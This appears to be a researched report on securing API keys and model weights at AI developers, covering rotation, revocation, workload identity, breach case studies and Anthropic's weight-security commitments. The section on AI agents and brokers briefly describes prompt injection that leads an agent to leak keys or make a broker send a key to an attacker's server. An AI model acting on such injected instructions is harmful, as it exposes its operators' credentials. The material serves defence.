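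Narrow permissions limit what a thief can do with a leaked key. A script that needs one public model should have a key for that model only. After a 2024 breach exposed secrets that users had stored in Spaces, its service for hosting apps, Hugging Face dropped tokens that belonged to whole organisations and began moving to tokens with more specific permissions, according to OECD's *Hugging Face Spaces Platform Breach Exposes Authentication Secrets* (2024). A service can also accept a key only from the customer's own network addresses, so that a leaked key doesn't work from anywhere else.

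A spending cap limits the bill from a stolen API key. A thief who could otherwise spend $100,000 in a day would reach a cap of $2,000 a month in about half an hour. The customer's own service would then stop too, because the thief has used up the budget. Giving each program its own key and cap confines the interruption to one program.

A scanner can catch many keys before they leave a programmer's computer. It runs when the programmer tries to save or upload a change, looks for text that resembles a key, and blocks the change if it finds any. This is the best time to catch a key, because once it has leaked, the only safe response is to replace it. Many issuers start all their keys with the same letters, which makes them easy to recognise. Ordinary passwords have no such pattern, so scanners often miss them.

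The CISA contractor switched the scanner off. An organisation can prevent this in the GitHub accounts it manages, but probably not in an account that an employee opens privately. Adam Boileau, a security podcaster quoted by KrebsOnSecurity, doubts that any technical control can stop someone from doing that. He may be too pessimistic, since a company can block personal accounts on its own network. It can't do much about a file that has already reached a home computer, but it can avoid giving the contractor a key that works from home.

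### Replacing a key with a short-lived credential

Instead of storing a key, a program can prove its identity each time it needs access. Security engineers call this workload identity, where a workload is a running program.

Suppose an AI developer runs a nightly program that tests its newest model on 5,000 questions and saves the scores. The engineer who wrote it created a storage key and pasted it into the program's settings file. Anyone with the key can read and write everything her team stores, including old checkpoints. A year later, copies of the file are in the code repository, on four laptops and in a backup.

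With workload identity, the engineer deletes the key, and the program gets access to storage like this:

1. The system that starts the program gives it a signed identity document, which names the program and the machine and soon expires.
2. The program sends this document to a token service and asks for permission to save scores.
3. The token service checks the signature and the expiry time, then looks up what this program may do.
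4. It returns a credential that can add files to the scores folder for the next five minutes.
5. If the program needs longer, it asks again.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| What the settings file contains | A storage key | The address of the token service |
| What the credential opens | Everything the team stores, including checkpoints | The scores folder, for adding files only |
| How long a stolen copy works | Until someone revokes it | Five minutes at most |
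| Whose name appears in the storage log | The team's | The program's |

The new credential is usually still a bearer credential, so a thief who gets it before it expires can use it. In five minutes, an attacker working at the average pace of the Hugging Face attack could take about 24 actions. If the credential could read checkpoints, a thief with a 10-gigabit connection could copy 375 gigabytes in that time, which is three-quarters of a model with a trillion weights stored at 4 bits each. For credentials that can access weights, a narrow scope therefore matters at least as much as a short lifetime.

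The method is well established within large companies. McDaniel says that Google's servers stopped using API keys with each other more than ten years ago. SPIFFE, an open standard based on similar ideas, is about eight years old, and a free program called SPIRE implements it. Cloud providers such as AWS run their own token services.

Using workload identity between companies is newer. Each company's token service has to recognise the other's identity documents, and the Internet Engineering Task Force is still drafting a standard for this. An API key is much simpler to set up with an outside supplier, which helps explain why so many remain. In GitGuardian's data, long-lived secrets account for 60% of violations of companies' own secrets policies.

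McDaniel, who works for GitGuardian, recalls telling a startup founder that if he built his platform this way, he would never need GitGuardian's services. This advice could lose GitGuardian a customer, so it is more credible than the company's statistics on the size of the problem.

### Letting an AI agent use a service without seeing the key

Anything an AI agent reads can turn up in what it writes. If an agent prints its settings while debugging, the keys in them enter the model's context. They may then reach the company that runs the model, the session log, and a file that the agent later publishes. An attacker could also use prompt injection to make the agent send out any keys it can find.

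A developer can avoid this by putting a broker, a separate program that holds the key, between the agent and the service. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* evaluates a design of this kind, built around a vault. A typical broker would handle a request as follows:

1. The agent asks the broker to do something, such as add a comment to a repair ticket. It sends no key.
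2. The broker checks which agent is asking and whether the rules allow the action.
3. The broker fetches the key from the secret store, attaches it to the request and sends the request to the service.
4. The broker removes any trace of the key from the reply, then passes the reply to the agent.

The agent can't reveal a key it has never received, however an attacker words the instructions. But the developer has to fix the address where the broker may send each key. If the agent can choose the address, an attacker can persuade it to request a page from the attacker's server, and the broker will send the key there. The broker also has to run where the agent can't read its files or memory, because an agent with administrator rights on the same machine could take the key directly.

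An agent can still misuse a service it reaches through a broker. If it is allowed to delete files, it can delete all of them without seeing a key. The broker's rules must therefore set the same narrow scopes and spending caps that a key would need, and a person must still approve actions that could expose weights. Google's safe proxies, which run a limited set of commands on employees' behalf, work in much the same way.

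If a service accepts short-lived credentials, giving the agent one of those may be simpler than using a broker, since it will have expired by the time anyone finds it in an old log. Brokers are most useful for the many outside services that accept only a permanent key.

### Protecting the first credential

A program needs a credential to open a secret store. If a developer puts that credential in a settings file, someone who steals the file can fetch every key the program was allowed to use. If the developer moves the credential to a second, better-protected store, the program needs another credential to open that one. McDaniel recommends a free book on this problem, *Solving the Bottom Turtle*, named after the old joke that the world rests on an endless stack of turtles.

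Workload identity solves much of the problem because something else confirms the program's identity, so the program doesn't need a secret of its own to begin with. A cloud provider knows which machines it has started and for which customer, so it can sign a statement that only programs on a given machine can collect. SPIRE can check this statement, then use the machine's operating system to identify the program making the request. On servers with confidential computing, the processor's signed report on the software it has loaded can serve the same purpose.

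This moves the trust to the identity service and the token service. Anyone who holds the identity service's signing key can forge a document for any program, so that key belongs in a hardware security module. An administrator who can edit the token service's rules could let the nightly test program read checkpoints and then use the program to copy them, so changes to those rules need a second person's approval, just as changes to an access list do.

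An intruder who takes control of a machine can also request new credentials in the name of the programs running there. The token service grants them because the requests come from a genuine machine. Short expiry times and revoking individual credentials don't help much while the intruder remains in control, because the intruder can request more. The developer has to make the token service refuse all requests from the machine, then rebuild the machine from clean software before restoring its access.

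## Rotating and revoking keys

Credentials that expire within an hour can't yet replace every key. Many outside services accept only a permanent API key, and a wrapping key has to stay available for as long as anyone may need to open the weights it protects. The longer a key lasts, the more chances people have to copy it. Developers therefore replace long-lived keys from time to time and revoke any key they think has leaked.

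### Rotation, revocation and expiry

Scheduled rotation replaces a key with a new one even when nobody suspects that the old key has been compromised. Revocation disables a key immediately, usually because someone may have stolen it. Expiry disables a credential automatically on a date the issuer set when creating it.

Rotation and revocation are easy to confuse because both usually end with a new key. In a scheduled rotation, the old key can keep working alongside the new one for a while so that no program loses access, but after a leak this overlap gives the thief more time to use the old key.

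*Source-Known Identifiers* (2026), a design for record numbers that servers check with a secret key, lets servers keep accepting numbers made with earlier keys after a routine key change. If a key is compromised, the operator removes it from every server and reissues the affected numbers where necessary.

*Post-Quantum Identity-Based TLS for 5G Service-Based Architecture and Cloud-Native Infrastructure* (2026) proposes keys that expire automatically. Each program's key belongs to a numbered period, such as a day, and stops being valid when the system moves to the next number. In an emergency, an operator can advance the number early for the affected services. A blocklist can also stop a particular program from collecting a new key, which matters if an intruder still controls it.

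### Changing a key without an outage

Suppose four programs at an AI developer use one API key to save test results with an outside supplier. The developer can replace the key without interrupting any of them:

1. An administrator, or preferably an automated tool, creates a new key with the same permissions or narrower ones.
2. The supplier accepts both keys.
3. The developer moves all four programs to the new key.
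4. The developer watches the supplier's log until nothing uses the old key.
5. The developer disables the old key but doesn't delete it, so that staff can switch it back on if something breaks.
6. After a further wait, the developer deletes it.

The fourth step is the hardest to get right. Even if the log shows no use of the old key for a week, a program that runs once a month may still depend on it, and a program that restores backups might not run for a year. The developer therefore needs both the log and a list of every program that uses the key. Disabling the old key on a weekday morning also helps, because the people who could repair a forgotten program are at work.

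The overlap between the old and new keys gives a thief more time to use the old one. If the developer replaces a key every 90 days and allows two weeks for the change, each key works for 104 days.

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, tells users who suspect a leak to stop the task and then immediately revoke or rotate the key. Next, they should save the session record and logs, which show where the key went, and only then delete the key from files. Cleaning up the files first may destroy the evidence while the thief is still using the key.

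The developer also has to revoke the key everywhere at once. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) describes web applications whose build process had put the same credentials into both the live and test versions. If staff replace the key only in the live version, an attacker who found it in a test version still has access. Staff also have to remove the key from the build process, or the next build will publish the new key.

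### How long a key should last

NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* calls the time during which legitimate users may use a key its cryptoperiod. A short cryptoperiod limits how much a thief can do with one stolen key and how long an attacker has to break into the place that holds it. It also limits the material an attacker can use to work out the key mathematically. This last danger usually matters less with strong ciphers, because breaking into a system can take less time and money than breaking the cipher.

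NIST lists 14 factors that affect the length of a cryptoperiod. They include whether the key is in a tamper-resistant device or on a personal computer, how many copies exist, how often administrators leave, and how staff install a replacement. The amount of data under the key, how long the data must stay secret, and the attacker's skill and money also matter. Model weights can stay sensitive for years and may interest capable states, which are reasons to change their keys often. Keeping the wrapping key in a hardware security module is a reason to change it less often.

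In the 2025 draft of NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management*, Barker and Barker suggest replacing a private key that proves identity after one to two years. They allow at most two years for a secret key that grants privileges, which is probably the closest match to an API key. They describe these periods as rough guidelines, and NIST took comments on the draft until 5 February 2026. The main reason to prefer one year to two is that it gives others less time to get hold of the key. That is sensible, but it doesn't show whether replacing keys every 90 days would be better than either.

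### Half the period, on average

A key that leaks at a random moment has, on average, half its lifetime left. A 90-day key would work for another 45 days, and a one-hour credential for another 30 minutes. The table also shows the chance that the credential still works a given time after the leak if nobody revokes it.

| Lifetime | Average time left | Still works after 5 minutes | Still works after 30 days |
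|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | over 99.99% | 92% |
| 90 days | 45 days | over 99.99% | 67% |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 99.7% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 92% | 0% |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 0% | 0% |

Leaks don't always happen at random times. A programmer who publishes a key on the day she creates it gives a thief nearly 90 days to use it. And if a build tool copies the current key into a public web page, rotation doesn't help, because each new key leaks as soon as the tool runs.

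Several security companies have planted AWS keys in public places to see how soon attackers would use them. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found that an attacker was using keys within five minutes of their exposure on GitHub. In a test by Clutch Security, attackers took a few minutes to exploit keys on GitHub and on Docker Hub, a site for sharing packaged software, according to Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024). They took several hours to exploit keys on PyPI, which distributes Python packages.

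Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes a test in which the company put each of 75 keys in a private repository, then made the repositories public for between one minute and 12 hours. No one noticed the repositories for about six minutes. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) reports that attackers tested most of the keys they took from a decoy AI system in under 90 seconds. That figure deserves less weight because it comes from a blog post about five days of observation.

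Exposed keys can go untried for longer in less closely watched places. An author at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the internet, put keys on GitHub and in a website. Someone tried the GitHub keys within minutes, but nobody tried the website's keys for days. The author warned that the test was small and that a crawler might have collected the website's keys long before anyone tried them.

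Rotating keys every 90 days offers almost no protection against attackers who act within five minutes, and even a credential that expires after an hour would usually still be valid when they used it. Automatic detection is more useful against them. According to IT Brew's *honeypot finds cryptojackers moving fast* (2023), GitHub detected Unit 42's exposed key within two minutes. AWS automatically restricts many keys that leak this way, and Unit 42 had to remove that restriction to see what the attacker would do. But this defence only works if scanners recognise the key and watch the place where it leaks.

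A fast attacker may need only one credential to gain much wider access. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* describes an intruder who found test credentials in public cloud storage in November 2025 and had full administrator access eight minutes later. A credential that expires after one hour and leaks at a random moment in that hour has at least eight minutes left 87% of the time.

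Rotation and expiry help most against slower thieves, such as someone who finds a key in last year's backup or steals a thousand keys and takes a month to sort through them.

### How long leaked keys go on working

In January 2025, GitGuardian retested secrets that it had found and confirmed as working in 2022, and nearly 70% still worked. A year later, just above 64% did. So only about one in twelve of the secrets that still worked in January 2025 stopped working during the year. At that rate, half of those left would still work nearly eight years later.

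GitGuardian's sample includes only the kinds of secret it can test, and some of those secrets may belong to abandoned, empty accounts. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* also cautions that GitGuardian's leak counts don't show whether anyone exploited the leaks. But academic research has also found that keys can keep working long after they become public. Demir and colleagues found working keys on websites and looked for them in up to five years of old copies of the pages. The keys had been public for 12 months on average, and the longest for 60.

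Demir and colleagues then emailed the owners, reaching about 71% of the sites, and checked every day for two weeks. The number of keys visible on the sites fell by half, from 1,405 to 706, but the number that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. Many owners had deleted the key from the page without revoking it, so anyone who had saved the page could still use it. After 172 days, 660 keys still worked, and the number visible had risen again to 1,019, probably because owners had put keys back by accident.

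Revocation rates varied widely between services. Owners revoked 55% of the AWS keys within two weeks, but only one key each for Telegram and the link-shortening service Bitly. Demir and colleagues suggest that some owners thought deletion was enough, some keys were unused or harmless, and some served several purposes and would have been hard to replace. An owner who doesn't know what revoking a key will break has a reason to delay, and an up-to-date list of the programs that use the key would remove much of that uncertainty.

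### Microsoft's old signing key

In 2023, a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into email accounts at the US State and Commerce Departments using a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Microsoft's login service used the key to sign the tokens that let people into their accounts. Anyone with such a key can forge new tokens whenever the old ones expire, so short-lived tokens don't help.

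The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, investigated the breach. According to its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. The company had automated key rotation for business accounts but still rotated consumer account keys by hand, and infrequently. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to this manual process, it stopped rotating the consumer keys. Microsoft had no automatic alert to warn staff how old the keys were.

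The intruders reached accounts at 22 organisations, along with 503 related personal accounts. The State Department noticed them on 15 June 2023, and Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June. The group almost immediately tried to get back into the same mailboxes by phishing, which suggests the revocation worked.

If Microsoft had retired the key on time and made its servers reject it, the key would have stopped working more than two years before the attack. That might not have stopped the group, because the method it used to get this key might also have yielded a newer one. Microsoft examined 46 theories about the theft, but by the time of the review it still didn't know how the group had obtained the key. The attack also needed a separate flaw that let a consumer key open government email.

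### The four credentials Cloudflare missed

In October 2023, intruders at the login supplier Okta obtained thousands of credentials belonging to its customer Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites. Cloudflare set out to replace them all but left out one token and three service accounts (accounts that programs use) because staff mistakenly believed they were unused. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, describes what happened next.

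On 14 November, 27 days after the Okta breach, an intruder began testing the missed credentials. By the next day, the intruder was inside Cloudflare's internal wiki and repair-tracking system, reading about password resets, the replacement of secrets and Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. The intruder later opened 120 code repositories and copied 76 of them to a server inside the company. Cloudflare couldn't tell whether the copies had left its network, so it assumed they had.

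A 90-day rotation schedule would probably not have prevented this. A 90-day key that leaks at a random point in its lifetime has a 70% chance of still working 27 days later, while a one-hour credential would have expired within an hour of leaking.

Revoking the stolen credentials was also no longer enough once the intruder was inside. On 16 November, the intruder used one of the service accounts to create an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, and on 22 November installed remote-control software. Cloudflare had to find and remove both. It then replaced more than 5,000 credentials, including some it had no evidence anyone had touched, and made the wider clean-up its main technical project until 5 January. Prince and colleagues say the intruder reached no customer data, which they credit to the company's other access controls.

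### Why NIST gave up on changing passwords

Opponents of forced key rotation can cite NIST's guidelines on passwords. NIST has advised against periodic password changes since 2017, and in the 2025 revision it told organisations not to require them unless there is evidence of a compromise.

The main reason is that people choose predictable replacements. In 2010, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter studied old accounts at the University of North Carolina, which had required users to change their passwords every three months. For 17% of the accounts, someone who knew one password could guess the next in fewer than five tries. A person who has to replace "Tulip!7" will often pick "Tulip!8", which a thief with the old password can easily guess.

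This objection doesn't apply to random machine keys. When a program generates a new key at random, the old key reveals nothing about it. Nobody has to remember the key, so nobody is tempted to make it simple.

But frequent changes can still cause outages and mistakes. If a developer's staff replace 500 keys by hand every 90 days, they make about 2,000 changes a year, or eight every working day. If one change in 200 causes an outage, the developer has ten outages a year. Staff in a hurry may also paste new keys into chat messages. NIST warns that frequent manual changes can increase the risk of exposure, and that making fewer, well-controlled changes may be wiser. It adds that short cryptoperiods can do more harm than good where an outage is the main concern.

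A developer should therefore automate rotation before making it more frequent. Microsoft should have automated rotation after its outage, but it stopped the manual process without having an automatic one ready.

Regular rotation also gives staff practice. They learn which programs depend on each key, so they can replace it the same day if it leaks. Without that practice, they may spend the first few hours of an emergency finding out which programs use the key.

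### Replacing the keys that protect weights

The wrapping key, which encrypts the data keys, is far easier to replace than the data keys, which encrypt the weights. To replace it, the key management system unwraps each data key with the old wrapping key and wraps it again with the new one, leaving the weight files unchanged. For 1,000 checkpoints, each with its own 32-byte data key, the system re-encrypts only 32 kilobytes.

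To replace a data key, a program has to decrypt the whole model and encrypt it again. At 2 gigabytes a second, this takes about 17 minutes for a 2-terabyte model, or more than 11 days for 1,000 checkpoints of that size on one machine. The developer must also replace or delete every backup encrypted with the old key. The program handles decrypted weights, so it needs the same review and limits on outgoing data as any other program that reads them.

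NIST notes that keys for stored data generally have longer cryptoperiods because changing a key means re-encrypting the data. Its 2025 draft suggests limiting a data key by the amount of data it encrypts, for example to a single file, and a wrapping key by the number of keys it wraps. An AI developer could apply this by giving each checkpoint its own data key, so that one leaked data key exposes only one checkpoint. The draft also allows a key to decrypt old data long after it has stopped encrypting new data.

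Which key to replace depends on what a thief has taken:

| What the thief has | Does a new wrapping key help? | Does a new data key help? |
|---|---|---|
| The old wrapping key only | Yes, if no data key wrapped with it survives where the thief can get it | Yes, if the developer wraps it with a new wrapping key |
| The data key, but not the encrypted weights | No | Yes, once the old encrypted copies are gone |
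| The data key and the encrypted weights | No | No |
| A decrypted copy of the weights | No | No |

Old backups are a weak point in the first case. A thief who has the old wrapping key and finds last year's backup can unwrap the data key in it. That data key still opens today's files if the developer has changed only the wrapping key. *ACE-GF* (2025) describes a design that locks one root secret with a replaceable credential, and includes a similar warning that changing the credential doesn't stop someone who already has the root secret, or who has an old locked copy and the credential that opens it.

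When a cloud key service automatically rotates a wrapping key, it typically uses the new version for new data keys and keeps the old version to unwrap existing ones. Turning on automatic rotation after a suspected leak therefore doesn't change how existing models are protected until the developer also rewraps their data keys.

If a thief steals a credential with permission to unwrap data keys, the developer has to revoke the credential, because it will work with a new wrapping key too. The developer then has to check the log for data keys that the thief has already unwrapped and replace those.

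The same distinction applies to API keys in a secret store. *SUDP* (2026), a protocol that lets AI agents use secrets, requires operators to replace the secret, revoke the old one and change the encryption around it. Without replacement and revocation, the outside service will keep accepting the stolen secret.

### Who should approve a rotation or a revocation

A tested program that rotates keys on a schedule doesn't need a person to approve each rotation. But two people should approve any change to the program, its schedule or its list of recipients, because someone who could edit that list alone could add themselves and receive every new key. Changing a wrapping key manually is rare and important enough that two people should approve it too.

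Deleting an old key needs the most care. If someone deletes a wrapping key before the system has rewrapped every data key it protects, nobody can decrypt the models that use the remaining data keys. Two people should therefore approve the deletion, and the system should wait, perhaps 30 days, before carrying it out.

An urgent revocation should need only one person on duty. At Cloudflare, an alert reached the security team at 16:00 on 23 November, and the team disabled the intruder's service account at 16:35. The company didn't formally declare an incident until 17:43. If staff had been required to wait for that declaration, the intruder would have had another 68 minutes. A thief who can copy a model's weights in 27 minutes could take more than half of them while staff spend 15 minutes looking for a second approver.

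The person on duty also shouldn't wait for proof that a leaked key is dangerous before revoking it. Demir and colleagues told a developer of software for radio transmitters that his GitHub key was public. He replied that it could only read public code, then checked and found that it gave full access. Testing whether a leaked key works isn't a reliable way to decide. According to GitGuardian, companies that act only on secrets they can verify this way miss 46% of the critical ones.

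If one person can revoke keys alone, that person can cause an outage by mistake or on purpose. The developer can limit the damage by letting that person disable keys but not delete them, and by alerting colleagues whenever a key is disabled. After perhaps ten keys in an hour, the system could require a second person's approval, so disabling thousands of keys after a large leak would also take two people. Switching a key back on should take two people, because a thief who has just lost access may try to talk someone into restoring it.

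A compromised wrapping key needs a slightly different response, because disabling it completely would prevent any server that restarts from loading the model. Servers that are already running would keep working, since they have the decrypted weights in memory. NIST's draft says that a compromised key must not encrypt anything new but may still decrypt existing data under controlled conditions. One person could therefore block every user of the wrapping key except the reviewed program that moves data keys to a new wrapping key. The draft also calls for a written recovery plan that lists every key, the people to notify and the people who will carry out the recovery.

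## What AI developers say they do, and who checks it

Most of what outsiders know about how AI developers guard their weights comes from the developers themselves. Their statements bind them to different degrees. When a company describes its controls, it tells outsiders what it had in place at the time, but it may later drop them. When it commits to a control, employees and critics can hold it to that commitment. When it states a goal, it tells them only what it hopes to do.

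### Anthropic's second person

In October 2024, Anthropic set out a non-binding plan to end persistent, high-privilege access to its weights. Staff would have to use a hardware login device, give a reason and get a colleague's approval, and would then get temporary access with as few permissions as possible. The company also planned to build research tools that don't need direct access to the weights, and to set up decoys, including fake model weights, to reveal intruders.

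By the following May, Anthropic had put much of this in place. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards the company introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's own standard for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied the standard as a precaution, because it hadn't established whether Claude Opus 4 was such a model.

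The ASL-3 measures include more than 100 new security controls. One of them, two-party control, requires any employee who needs access to the weights to log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get one other person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

Anthropic's description of this control omits the time limit, the number of employees who may make requests, and who picks the second person, all of which affect how well the control works. If requesters can choose their own approvers, the control is much weaker than it sounds.

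The company disclosed even less about encryption keys. It lists encryption among its network measures but doesn't say who can use the keys, whether they are split, or how often it changes them. Some secrecy is reasonable, since naming the key holders would help a kidnapper or a hacker. But disclosing how many people it takes to use a wrapping key probably wouldn't help a thief much.

Anthropic also requires extra reviews for some changes to sensitive code, and a named team must own the most critical parts. It uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files, and to recheck minor updates to changes that people have already approved. Anthropic says this is "to augment" review, which leaves it unclear whether a person always reads the final version, as SLSA's strictest source level requires.

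Anthropic's limits on outgoing data were still preliminary in May 2025. The company found that introducing them forced it to work out how data was leaving its internal systems, which also helped it detect attacks. Its planned work included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". So some exceptions existed, though Anthropic didn't say whether any applied to two-party control.

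### Which employees the standard leaves out

Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and what it called basic insiders. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, insiders working for a state, and states that target the company specifically.

The word "sophisticated" is misleading because Anthropic defines it by access, not skill. A sophisticated insider has persistent access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, while a basic insider has no access to them. Even a disorganised thief like Linwei Ding, the engineer who took Google's chip designs, would count as sophisticated if his job let him request access to the weights.

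Everyone who can use the two-party system is therefore a sophisticated insider. The control makes it harder for these employees to steal the weights, but Anthropic doesn't promise in its standard that the control will stop them.

Until 14 May 2025, the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reasons for widening the exclusion. Anthropic was concerned about large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) was more likely than theft to cause this. It also thought that the few employees capable of stealing the weights did not significantly affect the risk.

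The second reason is weaker than the first. A single employee can put a model online for anyone to download, as in the leak that Mistral blamed on a customer's employee. When the policy was discussed on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter doubted that a company could be highly protected from organised criminals if it excluded many of its technical staff, since hacking an insider is a typical way to get in.

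ASL-3 is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop insiders, including those whose jobs give them access. ASL-3 leaves out that last group, so a developer could meet it and still fall short of SL3.

### What the 2026 rewrite changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 2.2, effective May 2025, still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The original version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls these "if-then" commitments, meaning that if a model gained a dangerous ability, stricter safeguards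 had to follow.

Version 3.0 replaced this in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

That is a serious argument about pausing, which could make a company lose its lead. It applies much less to measures such as a second approver, which a company can adopt without falling behind rivals that don't. Anthropic's current policy partly reflects this. The company commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, but reserves the right to change the specific measures.

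The table sorts Anthropic's main statements on weight security by how far they bind it.

| Statement | Date | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Staff will need another person's approval to reach the weights, and standing access will end | October 2024 | Non-binding plan |
| Two-party control and preliminary egress limits are in place | May 2025 | Description |
| Protections will stay at least as strong as ASL-3 | July 2026 | Commitment, but the measures may change |
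| Developers of the most dangerous models should have security roughly at RAND's SL4 | July 2026 | Recommendation to the industry |
| Anthropic will achieve a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 2027 | October 2026 | Public goal |

The recommendations are stricter than the commitments, particularly on insiders. For models that could automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic recommends restrictions that prevent even malicious employees with the highest access from gaining a significant ability to cause a catastrophe. It says these restrictions should cover the chief executive and the most privileged engineers, whom the 2025 standard left out. Anthropic does not promise to meet this recommendation on its own.

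Anthropic describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as public goals that it will grade itself against, not hard commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi objects that the change from version 2.2 broke promises many people had relied on, and he describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. He has a point, since a company that grades itself can also move its own deadlines.

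In May 2026, Anthropic openly postponed the first phase of a study of extreme security from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on more immediate improvements. It also said that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), it had built prototype environments to measure how much such isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to move some of the systems that answer users' requests into isolated environments soon. It had not focused on the physical security that would go with those environments.

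Anthropic (2026) added goals for physical security on 19 October, as it began building more of its own data centres. Another goal, due by January 2027, is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by human and AI insiders. These records would help catch misuse of approved access, which a second approver may miss. They would also be a valuable target, because anyone who can edit them can hide a theft.

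OpenAI and Google have also published descriptions of their protections, OpenAI in its reply to warnings from its staff and Google in its account of its production services. Neither description gives outsiders enough detail to work out how many people would have to cooperate to copy a leading model.

### Two lists to measure developers against

Readers can learn little from Anthropic's figure of more than 100 controls alone, because a company can count one safeguard as one control or as five. Checking a company's controls against a shared list makes it easier to see what is missing.

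RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, proposes such a list. Its 262 controls, adapted from NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, are meant to protect weights from organised cybercrime and insiders. They address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed the controls so that a developer could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months.

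If RAND's estimate is right, a developer that started when the list came out could finish between February and August 2027. That would be quick, given that in May 2025 Thiergart thought most leading developers were only finishing SL2. But the estimate is a design aim, and a company with thousands of researchers and several cloud suppliers may take longer.

Basing the list on NIST's catalogue should help auditors, who already know how to test many of these controls. But NIST lets each organisation decide which actions need dual authorization, so an auditor checking SL3 has to establish which actions the developer chose, as well as whether it has the control.

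The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* addresses top-priority operations by the most capable states. Its first version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings, buying hardware and developing an organisation's skills. The reasoning is that a developer can't add these at short notice, so one that may want SL5 by 2028 or 2029 has to start now. Some requirements come close to government security capabilities, and the standard identifies gaps that companies may be unable to fill without a government's help.

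This makes Anthropic's choice to leave physical security until later look more questionable. Software for approving requests can be rewritten in months, while a data centre built with the wrong walls, doors or cabling may be very expensive to fix. But prototypes can show which kind of building researchers could work in, and a company that skips them may build the wrong one.

### Whether cloud staff could take the weights

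Anthropic serves its models from data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In November 2025, on the day that Anthropic announced its partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia, Habryka argued on LessWrong that this arrangement probably broke the company's own policy. His argument runs as follows:

1. Anthropic's policy at the time promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, and didn't exempt those of its cloud providers.
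2. Claude is available in many of the providers' regions, so copies of the weights must be in many of their ordinary data centres.
3. With a senior executive's support, a team inside one of these companies could get physical access to the machines, for example by altering access logs or redirecting a new copy of the model to a different machine.
4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could read the weights from a machine's memory.
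5. Anthropic was therefore not protected against some of the attackers it had listed.

Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely. He put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. He also said the arrangement wasn't especially reckless, but he complained that a company should follow its policy as written.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. He couldn't discuss particular partners, but Anthropic's 2025 report lists what the company requires of them, including code review by several people, protection against insiders, audit logs and approval before anyone deploys a model. Those rules would hinder a rogue technician more than they would hinder an executive who could tell the approvers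 what to approve.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said instead that the threat was outside the policy's scope because people at a cloud provider can be insiders too, and the policy excludes sophisticated insiders. He also doubted that executives would support stealing from a partner. Others in the discussion agreed that the legal and commercial risks would be enormous. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's managers had cheated on emissions tests despite similar risks.

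The argument then moved to what "access" means. The policy defined sophisticated insiders as people with access to *systems that process* the weights, which could include a great many data-centre staff. Karnofsky said he had read it as people authorised to access the weights themselves, a much smaller group. Under that narrower reading, the exclusion doesn't cover most data-centre staff, and Habryka concluded that his original objection still stood. Karnofsky thought it would be quite difficult for people without authorised access to get the weights out, but said he wasn't personally confident of this.

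Habryka has the better case on the wording. Most readers would take a company's "insiders" to be its own staff, and he reported that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic read it differently. But the people he asked were not a neutral sample, and Karnofsky cited a US government definition of insider threats that he thought supported the broader meaning.

Whether the theft is technically possible is harder to settle. Another commenter argued that standing next to a server doesn't give anyone access to what is on it. Amazon designed its Nitro system, the hardware and software underneath its cloud servers, so that no employee can read customers' data. The security company NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka replied that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long record of breaking into it. He also cited an Anthropic paper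 setting out what protections data centres would need to withstand physical attacks, and inferred that data centres did not yet have them.

The TEE.fail attack on encrypted server memory supports Habryka's general point, but it doesn't show that the same method would work on the machines that run Claude. The review of Nitro is evidence about Amazon, not Google or Microsoft.

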